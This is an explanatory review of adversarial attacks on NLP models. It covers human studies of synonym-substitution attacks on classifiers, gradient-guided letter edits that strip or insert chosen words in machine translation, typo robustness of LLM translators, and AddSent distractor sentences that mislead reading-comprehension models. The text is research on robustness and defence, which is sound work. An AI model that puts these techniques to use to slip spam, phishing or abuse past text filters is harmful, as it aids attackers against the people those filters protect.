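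The wording of the question affects people's answers. Earlier studies often asked only whether two texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable. The researchers then added a note explaining that it wasn't enough for two words to fit the same context.

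In their main study, Hauser and colleagues showed workers 100 single replacements from each of four attacks, in excerpts of about 11 words. Workers rated on a seven-point scale whether each change preserved the excerpt's meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants read altered and original reviews of up to 50 words, one at a time. They labelled each review as positive or negative and guessed whether a computer had altered it. The table shows the four attacks that appear in both studies. BAE, like BERT-Attack, gets its replacements from BERT.

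| Attack | Replacements that preserved meaning (Hauser) | Texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi) | Texts people thought altered (Dyrmishi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Original texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their figures differ widely. A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so people can label it correctly even after one phrase has become nonsense. Hauser and colleagues also highlighted the changed word, which makes a bad replacement hard to overlook. Of the four attacks, BAE produced the texts that aroused the least suspicion and had the least reliable labels. Its replacements often fit the sentence so well that readers accept the new meaning.

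Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the texts altered by the nine attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would read the other 28.1% differently from the originals. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts, so the attacks probably caused only about 17 percentage points of the error rate. When an attack took its replacement words from HowNet, participants labelled only 63.5% of the altered texts correctly. Using HowNet had greatly raised the attack success rate in Yoo and colleagues' comparison, and part of that gain may have come from changing what the texts meant.

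One of the survey's results may be a coding error. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 73.0% of altered texts in which they saw no grammar errors but only 44.6% of those in which they saw some. However, their questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the two answers were swapped in the analysis, people were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, which makes more sense.

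People can also judge sentiment correctly after more word changes than some other tasks allow. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on a task that involves deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and people's accuracy fell to 71.5%. One replacement changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". A single word can make two questions different, and there may be no other clue to the right answer.

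### Stricter constraints, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues used people's ratings to set tighter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version they started from. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, measured with a different encoder, and rejected changes that LanguageTool flagged. The table shows the results against BERT.

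| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on Yelp went back up to 74.6%, whereas dropping the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. The altered texts also became harder to spot. On MR, workers told them from the originals 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% afterwards, where chance is 50%.

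These limits may be too strict, since Hauser and colleagues point out that they also exclude many replacements that people accept. With milder limits of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, always comparing with the original text, TextFooler still succeeded on 22.5% of AG's News items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. The chance that people accept a replacement rises gradually with its similarity score, so there is no obvious cutoff.

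Chiang and Lee make a different objection, that the stricter attack often just changes the form of a verb and depends on LanguageTool failing to flag the change. Some of the surviving examples are still fair. This attack made BERT misclassify the review recommending a Philip Glass soundtrack by changing "film" to "films", and the plural gives nobody a reason to think the reviewer liked the film. BERT does make such mistakes, but much less often than the original success rates suggest.

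In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a robustness test based on a standard set of language tasks, and filtered the examples after generating them. They kept automatically generated examples only if these also fooled other models, and discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four gave it its original label. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% before filtering to 9.0% afterwards. On MultiNLI, 8.9% of attempts by TextBugger, which uses misspellings, still counted as successes after filtering, compared with 1.6% of TextFooler's.

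The paper's own breakdown doesn't support its abstract's claim that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Before annotation, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool the other models or changing too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so 30% to 50% passed. Even this pass rate may be unrepresentative, since a text that fools several models is more likely than most to have changed its meaning.

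### From reported success to valid success

A rough way to correct a reported success rate is to multiply it by the share of successful examples that are valid:

valid success = reported success × share valid.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that share from their ratings of single replacements. They counted an example as valid only if every replacement in it preserved the meaning. If a replacement does so with probability q, and p(i) is the share of examples with i replacements, then

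share valid ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ.

A TextFooler example with one replacement preserves meaning 24% of the time (q = 0.24), one with two replacements 5.8% of the time and one with three 1.4%. The average is about 4% over the numbers of replacements TextFooler actually makes. For the other three attacks, it is between 1% and slightly under 4%. The paper therefore claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

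The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. But the estimate could also be too low if acceptable replacements cluster in certain texts. Suppose q is 0.48 in half the texts and zero in the other half. The average is still 0.24, but 11.5% of the examples with two replacements would be valid, twice as many as the formula gives.

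TextFooler's reported success rate on Yelp was 90.5%, so its valid success rate by this standard is 0.905 × 0.04, or about 3.6%. If an example only has to keep its label, Dyrmishi and colleagues' figure of 85.9% gives 0.905 × 0.859, or about 78%. Both calculations assume that the texts people judged were typical of TextFooler's successes on Yelp. They also understate what a more careful attacker could do, because an attack that rejected invalid texts would keep searching and might find a valid one.

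### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some recent papers use a language model as the judge instead. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o check the texts that five attacks, their own label-only LBA and four earlier ones, had altered to fool BERT. On MR, 66.2% of LBA's texts passed the check on meaning and 38.0% passed the check on fluency, the highest rates of the five. On AG's News, three of the earlier attacks scored 76% to 82% for meaning but only 10% to 14% for fluency. GPT-4o is an awkward judge because LBA could also fool it as a classifier on most MR reviews. The texts it judged were made to fool BERT, but some may have misled GPT-4o too.

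*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgements with people's. Two annotators and a version of Google's Gemini decided whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

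Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 82% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using the model as a judge, but it also shows that careful readers often disagree about whether a text still means the same.

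### When the text only has to do its job

A spammer's message only has to get past the filter and persuade someone to click, so it doesn't need to preserve the meaning of every word. A phrase like "clever smithereens" wouldn't necessarily stop someone from clicking. The studies above therefore apply a stricter standard than many attackers need to meet.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that security research should start from what a real attacker needs. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers don't mind these changes, just as readers of a pirated document don't mind changes to it. But a hidden voice command in a television advertisement has to sound innocent to whoever is in the room. They also distinguish an attacker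 who must get one particular message past a filter from one who can send any message that serves the purpose. The second attacker can write a new text instead of altering an existing one.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many malicious texts have to work on people after they have passed the filter. Readers may distrust a phishing email with strange vocabulary, and hate speech that no longer sounds hateful has failed. They agree, though, that the right criteria depend on the attack:

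| Purpose | What has to survive | Does it matter if the text looks altered? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing pirated material | The content | No, the audience is cooperating |
| Posting abuse | The insult | Little, if the target still understands it |
| Phishing or fake news | The message and its credibility | Yes |
| Testing a model's grasp of language | The correct answer | Only if the text stops being reasonable language |

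The last purpose needs the strictest check on the answer, since an error is uninformative if people would make it too. It also needs text that a competent reader could be expected to understand. Hauser and colleagues reported that the words TextFooler inserted into AG's News items appeared a median of 18 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced. A failure on such a text may only show that the classifier had rarely seen the new word, though that weakness is as useful to a spammer as any other.

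A low attack success rate under strict constraints therefore suggests that BERT handles ordinary synonyms well, but it doesn't show that a filter built on BERT is safe. Testing the filter's safety would require counting the harmful messages that get through and still work on their readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues come closest by asking whether readers are suspicious, but suspicion in a survey about altered text may poorly predict what people do with their email.

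## How do changed letters alter a machine translation?

In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. According to *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), the system had confused the Arabic word with another that differs from it by one letter. Nobody had altered the text in this case, but an attacker might be able to cause such an error on purpose by changing a letter or two.

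An attacker may want to ruin the whole translation, remove one word from it, or insert a word of their choosing. For systems from 2017 and 2018, random typos were enough to ruin a translation.

### Typos, scrambled words and natural errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added spelling errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and had three systems translate them into English. Char2char read and wrote single letters, Nematus used subword tokens, and charCNN kept words as units but built each word's representation from its letters.

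Belinkov and Bisk tested both natural and synthetic errors. They collected the natural ones, which were mistakes people had made, from Wikipedia's edit histories and the writing of language learners. They then replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, which changed about 40% of the words in the German test set. One kind of synthetic error swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, leaving the first and last in place, so that "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa" might become "Der Hnud shcläft auf dem Sfoa". Another replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the most extreme scrambled all the letters of every word. The table gives the BLEU scores for German.

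| System | Clean text | Natural errors | Swaps | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors did the least damage, but they also changed fewer words than keyboard typos did, so the table doesn't show that they do less damage per changed word. Having the model read text letter by letter helped only a little.

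Belinkov and Bisk also tested translation models on a German version of a well-known internet joke, a scrambled passage claiming that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter. A German speaker translated it correctly without having seen it before. Nematus copied most of the misspelled words into its English output, and charCNN's output included the phrase "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

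One reader and one passage are weak evidence that people could cope with all the noise in the table. The joke keeps the first and last letters of each word in place, and people might also be unable to read a text full of words like "iones" for "noise". Some of the natural errors also produce another real word. One German writer put "zieht" (pulls) instead of "sieht" (sees), and "pulls" is arguably the correct translation of what was written.

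Spelling correction recovered only part of the lost translation quality. Natural errors cut Google Translate's BLEU score on the German talks from 38.7 to 18.6. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker for each mistake raised the score to 25.0. In Czech, however, where a misspelled word often has many possible corrections, the checker made the translation slightly worse.

### Choosing a letter with the gradient

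Belinkov and Bisk chose their changes without looking at the system's output. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead used a white-box attack on a charCNN system to look for the most damaging changes.

The attack treats a letter edit as a vector. The model receives each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. With an alphabet of just d, h, n and u, n is (0, 0, 1, 0) and u is (0, 0, 0, 1), so changing n to u means adding v = (0, 0, −1, 1).

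Let J(x, y) be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct translation y a low probability. The attacker wants the edit that raises J most. Computing the true rise for every possible edit would take one run of the model per edit, so the attack uses a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps rising at the rate given by the gradient. For changing a letter a to b, this is

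J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

Both derivatives are taken at the position of the letter being changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the third letter of "Hund" they are −0.2 for n, 0.1 for m and 0.9 for k. Changing n to m would then raise the loss by about 0.3 and changing it to k by about 1.1, so the attacker prefers "Hukd" to "Humd".

One run of the model and one gradient computation provide all the derivatives. The dog sentence has 24 letters, and with an alphabet of 30 letters (ignoring capitals) there are 24 × 29 = 696 ways to replace one of them. An attacker can use the gradient to rank all 696, but without it would need 696 queries to test them. The attack treats other edits as combinations of replacements. For example, swapping the u and n in "Hund" replaces the second letter with n and the third with u, so the swap's estimated effect is the sum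 of the estimated effects of those two replacements.

The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how much replacing a letter will raise the loss, because it describes the slope at the starting point and a replacement is a large change. On the German test set, the estimate's rank correlation with the true rise in loss was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the edits in the same order. That was good enough for choosing edits. Gao and colleagues' gradient attack on classifiers had done badly, but it used the gradient only to pick which words to change, not to compare particular replacements.

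Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three ways of making several edits. The quickest, a one-shot attack, picks the best edit for each word separately and makes all the edits at once. Greedy search makes the best single edit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Beam search keeps the five most promising altered texts after each edit, ranking them by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. Greedy and beam search could change at most 20% of the characters.

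The attack never changed a word into another word in the system's vocabulary. Changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, would make the system output "nude", which is the right translation of the new word. The rule guards against such invalid examples, but it doesn't keep the text readable. In one case the attack turned "Wettbewerb" (competition) into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt".

### Removing a word or inserting one

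The same method works for all three of the attacker's goals, with a different loss for each. To ruin the whole translation (an untargeted attack), the attacker raises J(x, y). To remove a word t, the attacker raises J(x, yₜ), the loss on that word alone. Removing "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning, and removing "kidding" could turn a joke into a threat. To replace t with another word t′, the attacker lowers J(x, yₜ′), which makes the model more likely to output t′.

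One of the German sentences was "In den letzten Jahren hat sie sich zu einer sichtbaren Feministin entwickelt", which means roughly that she has become a visible feminist in recent years. Before the attack, the system translated it as "In the last few years, they've evolved to a safe feminist", which already got "she" and "visible" wrong. When the attack changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", only the last word of the translation changed, from "feminist" to "ruin".

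A good attack of this kind leaves the rest of the translation alone. Let T be the system's original translation, T_adv its translation of the altered text, and T_p the perfect result, which is T with only the chosen word removed or replaced. An attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker can't expect BLEU(T, T_adv) to reach 1, because even a perfect attack changes a word, and the division corrects for this.

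Suppose the original translation is "the dog is sleeping on the sofa" and the attacker wants to remove "dog". Replacing only that word with the unknown token gives a BLEU of 0.64 against the original. If the system instead writes "the cat is sleeping on the floor", BLEU is 0.43, and the ratio of the second score to the first is 0.68. The attack passes with the threshold α at 0.6 but fails at 0.7, because it also changed "sofa" to "floor". In the feminist example, the ratio was 1.00.

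The formula makes sense as a test of success only if the chosen word has disappeared from the translation. If the attack changed nothing, the ratio would be 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the failed attack would count as a success. The formula also compares the attacked translation with the system's own earlier one, not with a human translation, so it measures the attack's precision rather than the translation's quality.

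### Chosen edits against random ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their attack with a black-box attack that made the same kinds of edits at random. The table shows BLEU scores after one-shot attacks meant only to damage the translation. Without an attack, the systems scored about 38 for French and 32 for German.

| Edit to each word | French, chosen | French, random | German, chosen | German, random |
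|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insert a letter | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Delete a letter | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap two letters | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 |

In German, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with the gradient. Choosing edits this way adds little when almost any typo breaks the system. It helps most with replacements, probably because a random attacker has to guess a new letter as well as a position.

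The gradient mattered much more when the attacker wanted to remove one particular word. With the gradient, successful attacks needed an average of 1.9 character changes for both French and German sentences. Without it, they needed 7.7 for French and 6.5 for German. The attack with the gradient also succeeded far more often while leaving the rest of the translation intact. Inserting a chosen word was harder with or without the gradient, even when the system ranked that word second. The success rate for words ranked hundredth was less than a tenth of the rate for words ranked second.

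These results don't cover a black-box attacker who searches for the best word to change. The random attacker picked one of the four edits, applied it somewhere and tried again. For French, the paper reports 8,900 queries without the gradient and 2,300 with it. These seem to be totals for the whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, which would mean roughly eight queries per sentence without the gradient and two with it. An attacker with as many queries as TextFooler used on a short film review, about 166, could delete each source word in turn, see which deletion removes "feminist" from the English, and then misspell only that word. The attacker would need to see only the translations, not gradients or probabilities. Much of the gap between 1.9 and 7.7 may come from finding the right word rather than picking the right letter.

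### Retraining on noisy text

Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. One was a system that represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so "Hund" and "Hnud" get the same representation. On French, it scored 34.26 whether or not the letters were scrambled, but keyboard typos cut that score to 4.27, and it scored only 3.73 on clean Czech. It also represents "Lager" (camp) and "Regal" (shelf) identically, apart from the capitals.

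The other remedy was adversarial training, in this case on text with random errors. The table shows BLEU for charCNN on French.

| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 36.00 | 6.61 | 1.03 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 16.86 | 38.88 | 1.08 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 16.63 | 3.11 | 39.73 |
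| All three, mixed | 36.97 | 31.77 | 35.25 | 36.64 |

Training on one kind of noise helped the system handle that kind but hardly helped with the others. Training on a mix of all three produced a system that could handle each of them, but it scored 5.57 points lower on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk point out that people don't need separate practice for each kind of error.

Training on the mixture protected a system only against the kinds of noise in the mixture. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a French system on the same three kinds and then attacked it with chosen edits. It scored 7.08, barely better than the 5.36 of a system trained on clean text. Generating new white-box examples throughout training worked much better but took about three times as long as ordinary training. They trained their best system on clean text and a mix of white-box examples, natural errors and scrambled words.

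| Language | Clean text, before | Clean text, after | White-box attack, before | White-box attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.54 | 37.81 | 5.36 | 30.01 |
| German | 31.81 | 31.54 | 5.50 | 25.06 |
| Czech | 26.44 | 25.45 | 5.93 | 17.03 |

Retraining removed most of the damage in French and German, with almost no loss of quality on clean text. The test used a one-shot attack that made one edit per word and had no goal beyond doing damage, so it doesn't show whether the retrained systems would also resist an attack that keeps trying to remove a single word from the translation.

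Researchers disagree about whether synthetic errors can prepare a system for natural ones, and the choice of synthetic errors seems to matter a good deal. Belinkov and Bisk found that theirs didn't help. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% came from spelling by sound and 32% from leaving out letters, and none of their synthetic noise imitated either. But Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated that single replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps could produce 64% to 80% of the natural errors, depending on the language. Training on white-box examples made from these four edits, in the same proportions, raised the French score on natural errors from 19.17 to 23.65. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) also reports a clear benefit, at least for text with many mistakes.

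### An attack that learns where to strike

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network, called the agent, to attack translation systems by replacing whole tokens instead of letters. The agent goes through a sentence from left to right and either keeps each token or replaces it with a close neighbour in embedding space. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether the altered sentence still matches the reference translation of the original.

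The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a small reward at each token for as long as the sentence passes the discriminator's check, and a larger one at the end for the damage done,

r = [BLEU(y) − BLEU(y′)] / BLEU(y),

where y and y′ are the translations before and after the changes. Cutting BLEU from 40 to 30 gives r = 0.25, which the training multiplies by ten. The discriminator trains alongside the agent, so the agent can't rely on a fixed weakness in the check.

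Zou and colleagues describe the method as independent of the model's design, and it needs no gradients from the translation system. But it uses the system's vocabulary and embeddings and trains on the same sentence pairs as the system, so under NIST's definitions it would be a gray-box attack.

The attack altered a Chinese sentence about 40 million voters electing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. Among other changes, it wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with the digits 5 and 7 instead of Chinese characters, a change that would not confuse a Chinese reader. The system then translated the sentence as voters electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

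The table shows results for translation from Chinese by a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. People rated from 0 to 5 how well the altered texts kept their meaning.

| Attack | BLEU | Meaning rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.06 | – |
| Learned agent | 35.48 | 3.79 |
| Gradient search, 20% of tokens | 35.52 | 3.88 |
| Gradient search, 40% of tokens | 28.18 | 2.90 |
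| Random noise, 20% of tokens | 34.44 | 1.45 |

The agent did about as much damage as the gentler gradient search and kept the meaning about as well, but it runs much faster and, once trained, needs no reference translations. Random noise preserved meaning poorly. Even for English source texts, where it might be expected to leave words more recognisable, raters gave it only 2.2 to 2.4 for meaning when a fifth of the tokens were changed. These scores cast some doubt on the claim that people have no trouble with such text, although the raters may have marked down garbled words that they could still read.

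Agents trained against one type of network also worked against another. On English to German, the agent trained against the Transformer cut an older recurrent network's BLEU score from 25.35 to 17.18, while the agent trained against the recurrent network itself cut it only to 21.27, probably because it changed less of the text. In all three language pairs, the agent that changed more of the text did more damage to both networks' translations.

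### Language models and misspelled source text

The systems of 2018 learned from a few hundred thousand to a few million sentence pairs. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the typo tests on larger models. They measured quality with COMET, a trained model that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human reference. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the loss of quality as the share of misspelled words rose, which gives the number of points it would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for German to English:

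| Model | Clean score | Loss, swaps | Loss, keyboard typos | Loss, doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (one language pair) | 88.24 | 65.80 | 64.46 | 35.17 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 89.31 | 18.20 | 20.17 | 4.02 |
| Tower (language model) | 89.62 | 28.54 | 29.49 | 4.13 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 89.64 | 4.36 | 9.17 | 1.36 |

The four models score almost equally on clean text, but a swap in every word would lower OPUS's score by 15 times as many points as GPT-3.5's. None of the open models was specially trained or designed to resist typos. Size and the number of languages can't be the whole explanation, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS in a test on French, while a version of NLLB about the same size did well. Peters and Martins leave the cause open. *Typoglycemia under the Hood (2025)* reviews earlier tests, including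 tests of translation, and describes GPT-4 as the most robust model and close to people in coping with misspellings.

Real text contains far fewer errors than these tests. In a collection of Reddit posts that researchers often use to study noisy text, about 2% of the English words are misspelled. Peters and Martins also used German social media posts in which about 9% of the words needed correcting. OPUS's estimated translation quality was 4.04 points lower on the uncorrected posts than on the corrected ones, while GPT-3.5's was only 1.32 points lower. However, mistranslations by GPT-3.5 and NLLB are in fluent English even with heavy noise, so a reader who can't check the source has less warning of errors than with Nematus, whose output contained many German words.

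All these typos are random, so the results are comparable to the random columns in Ebrahimi and colleagues' table, not to an attempt to remove one word.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 2025 study of 18 open models and 12 languages, used more realistic typos. Its generator, MulTypo, replaces letters with their neighbours on that language's keyboard, never changes the first letter of a word, and swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. It could turn "Hund" into "Hudn" but not "Hnud", because the right hand types both u and n. German readers judged that 60% of its altered sentences looked natural, compared with 35% when the same kinds of edit ignored the keyboard.

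The study compared these typos with real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, using a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters:

| Source of typos | Translation score, 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 |
| Random edits | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |
| Wikipedia edits | 35.20 | 28.12 | 22.47 |

At a 10% error rate, the source of the errors made almost no difference. At higher rates, the real edits from Wikipedia did the most damage. The study suggests that models handle realistic typos better because they were trained on text with similar ones. That explanation fits the MulTypo row but not the Wikipedia row. However, some of the Wikipedia edits swap a word for one with a different meaning, so a faithful translation of the edited text should differ from the reference.

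All three model families in the study handled typos better when translating from English than when translating into it. The difference was largest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own alphabets and far less training text. Tower showed the same pattern in Peters and Martins' tests, where swaps lowered its score by 19 points when it translated from English to German and by 29 when it translated from German to English. Training text that is mostly English probably contains "teh" many times, but it may not contain a particular misspelling of a Georgian word.

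## Why does one added sentence mislead a reading-comprehension model?

Misspelling or replacing a word removes something the model needs, but the sentence about Jeff Dean misled the model even though the paragraph still contained the correct answer. Jia and Liang suspected that such models look for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, near words from the question, which works on most test questions. So they added sentences that contain both but don't answer the question.

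They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a string of words from the paragraph.

### Writing a distractor with AddSent

SQuAD includes the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, turns this question into a distractor in four steps.

AddSent first changes the question so that the correct answer no longer fits. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with near neighbours in GloVe vector space. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If AddSent finds nothing to change, it leaves the paragraph unchanged.

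Then it picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for a person is always "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that their software didn't recognise as any particular kind of name, so the fake answer is "Central Park", the one chosen for that type.

About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

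In the last step of writing the sentence, five crowd workers each correct it independently, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tries each remaining version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This takes at most five queries with altered paragraphs, and the attacker needs to see only the model's answers, as in a label-only attack.

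The finished sentence shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question. A careful reader can dismiss it, because a statement about NBC's foreign business can't answer a question about ABC's domestic one.

### AddOneSent and AddAny

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences, chosen at random. The attacker never queries the model and doesn't need its training data. For the ABC question, every model gets the same sentence about Central Park, regardless of the model's weaknesses.

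AddAny needs much more access to the model. It adds ten words that don't have to form a sentence, initially chosen at random from the 1,000 most frequent English words in a standard collection. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each one it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 most. Expected F1 is the average F1 of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities.

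In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer, 0.2 to a partly correct answer with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.1 to wrong answers. Expected F1 is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a new word changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, expected F1 falls to 0.6. The model still chooses the correct answer, so the attacker can see that the word helped only by looking at the probabilities. AddAny is therefore a score-based attack.

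The ABC question has seven words, so each position has 27 candidates and one pass over the ten positions takes 270 queries. AddAny makes up to six passes, and after the third it starts four more strings and works on all five at once. A single question can therefore take up to 4,860 queries, although the search stops as soon as the model's answer shares no words with the correct one.

A variant called AddCommon runs the same search without the words of the question.

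### What the models and people answered

Jia and Liang tested 1,000 SQuAD questions. They developed the attacks on two model designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several copies. The table gives the average F1 of these four systems.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing from the model | 43.4 |
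| AddSent | Answers | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Probabilities | 6.7 |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve published models that they hadn't used during development. Across all sixteen models, including the four used in development, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A model's score on the original paragraphs was a poor guide to its robustness. The model with the highest original score fell from 81.1 to 39.4, while Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader did better because it connects distant parts of a paragraph, and so finds more of the evidence for the correct answer.

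People's F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent. Most of that drop probably comes from how AddSent is scored rather than from the added sentences. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. If a group of readers gets 3% of questions wrong by chance, the probability that at least one of five such groups gets a given question wrong is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%.

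AddOneSent avoids this problem because it uses only one version, so it compares people and models more fairly. People scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the average of the sixteen models fell by almost 29 points, to 46.6.

Jia and Liang also checked the altered paragraphs and found almost all of them valid. In 100 cases where AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble, only one added sentence could be read as an answer to the question; AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." Nobody had checked AddAny's strings in advance, but Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of its successes, because the strings were gibberish.

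### Signs of word matching

When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main models chose words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people made a new mistake, they chose words from that sentence only 27.3% of the time. The models' new errors therefore came mainly from choosing the false sentence over the true one, rather than from the extra length of the paragraph.

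Jia and Liang took the questions a model had originally answered exactly right and compared those it got wrong after the sentence was added with those it still got right. For the BiDAF ensemble, 32.7% of the questions it still got right had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. This is what one would expect from a model that matches words, because a distractor made by changing one word of a long question still shares many words with it. To take an invented example, the short question "Who founded ABC?" would produce the distractor "Jeff Dean founded NBC", which shares only the word "founded".

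The ensemble also did better when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of its new errors. Repeated wording makes the true sentence a closer match to the question, so the distractor has stronger competition. Both comparisons are correlations, but they are what we would expect if the model relies on word matching.

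Some errors are hard to explain any other way. After AddSent added "Tanzania is curbing corruption" to the passage, the model answered the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" with "corruption".

Word matching with the question can't be the whole explanation, however, because AddCommon uses no words from the question except by accident, and it still cut average F1 by almost 30 points. Its strings may exploit quirks of each model, as AddAny's gibberish seems to. AddAny cut the BiDAF ensemble's F1 to 2.7 when it attacked the ensemble directly, but strings it had found by attacking either version of Match-LSTM left the ensemble with at least 54.8. AddSent's sentences, which misled all four models by resembling the question, transferred much better. Those selected by attacking any one model were harder for the other three than AddOneSent's random choices.

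### Retraining taught the model about the attack

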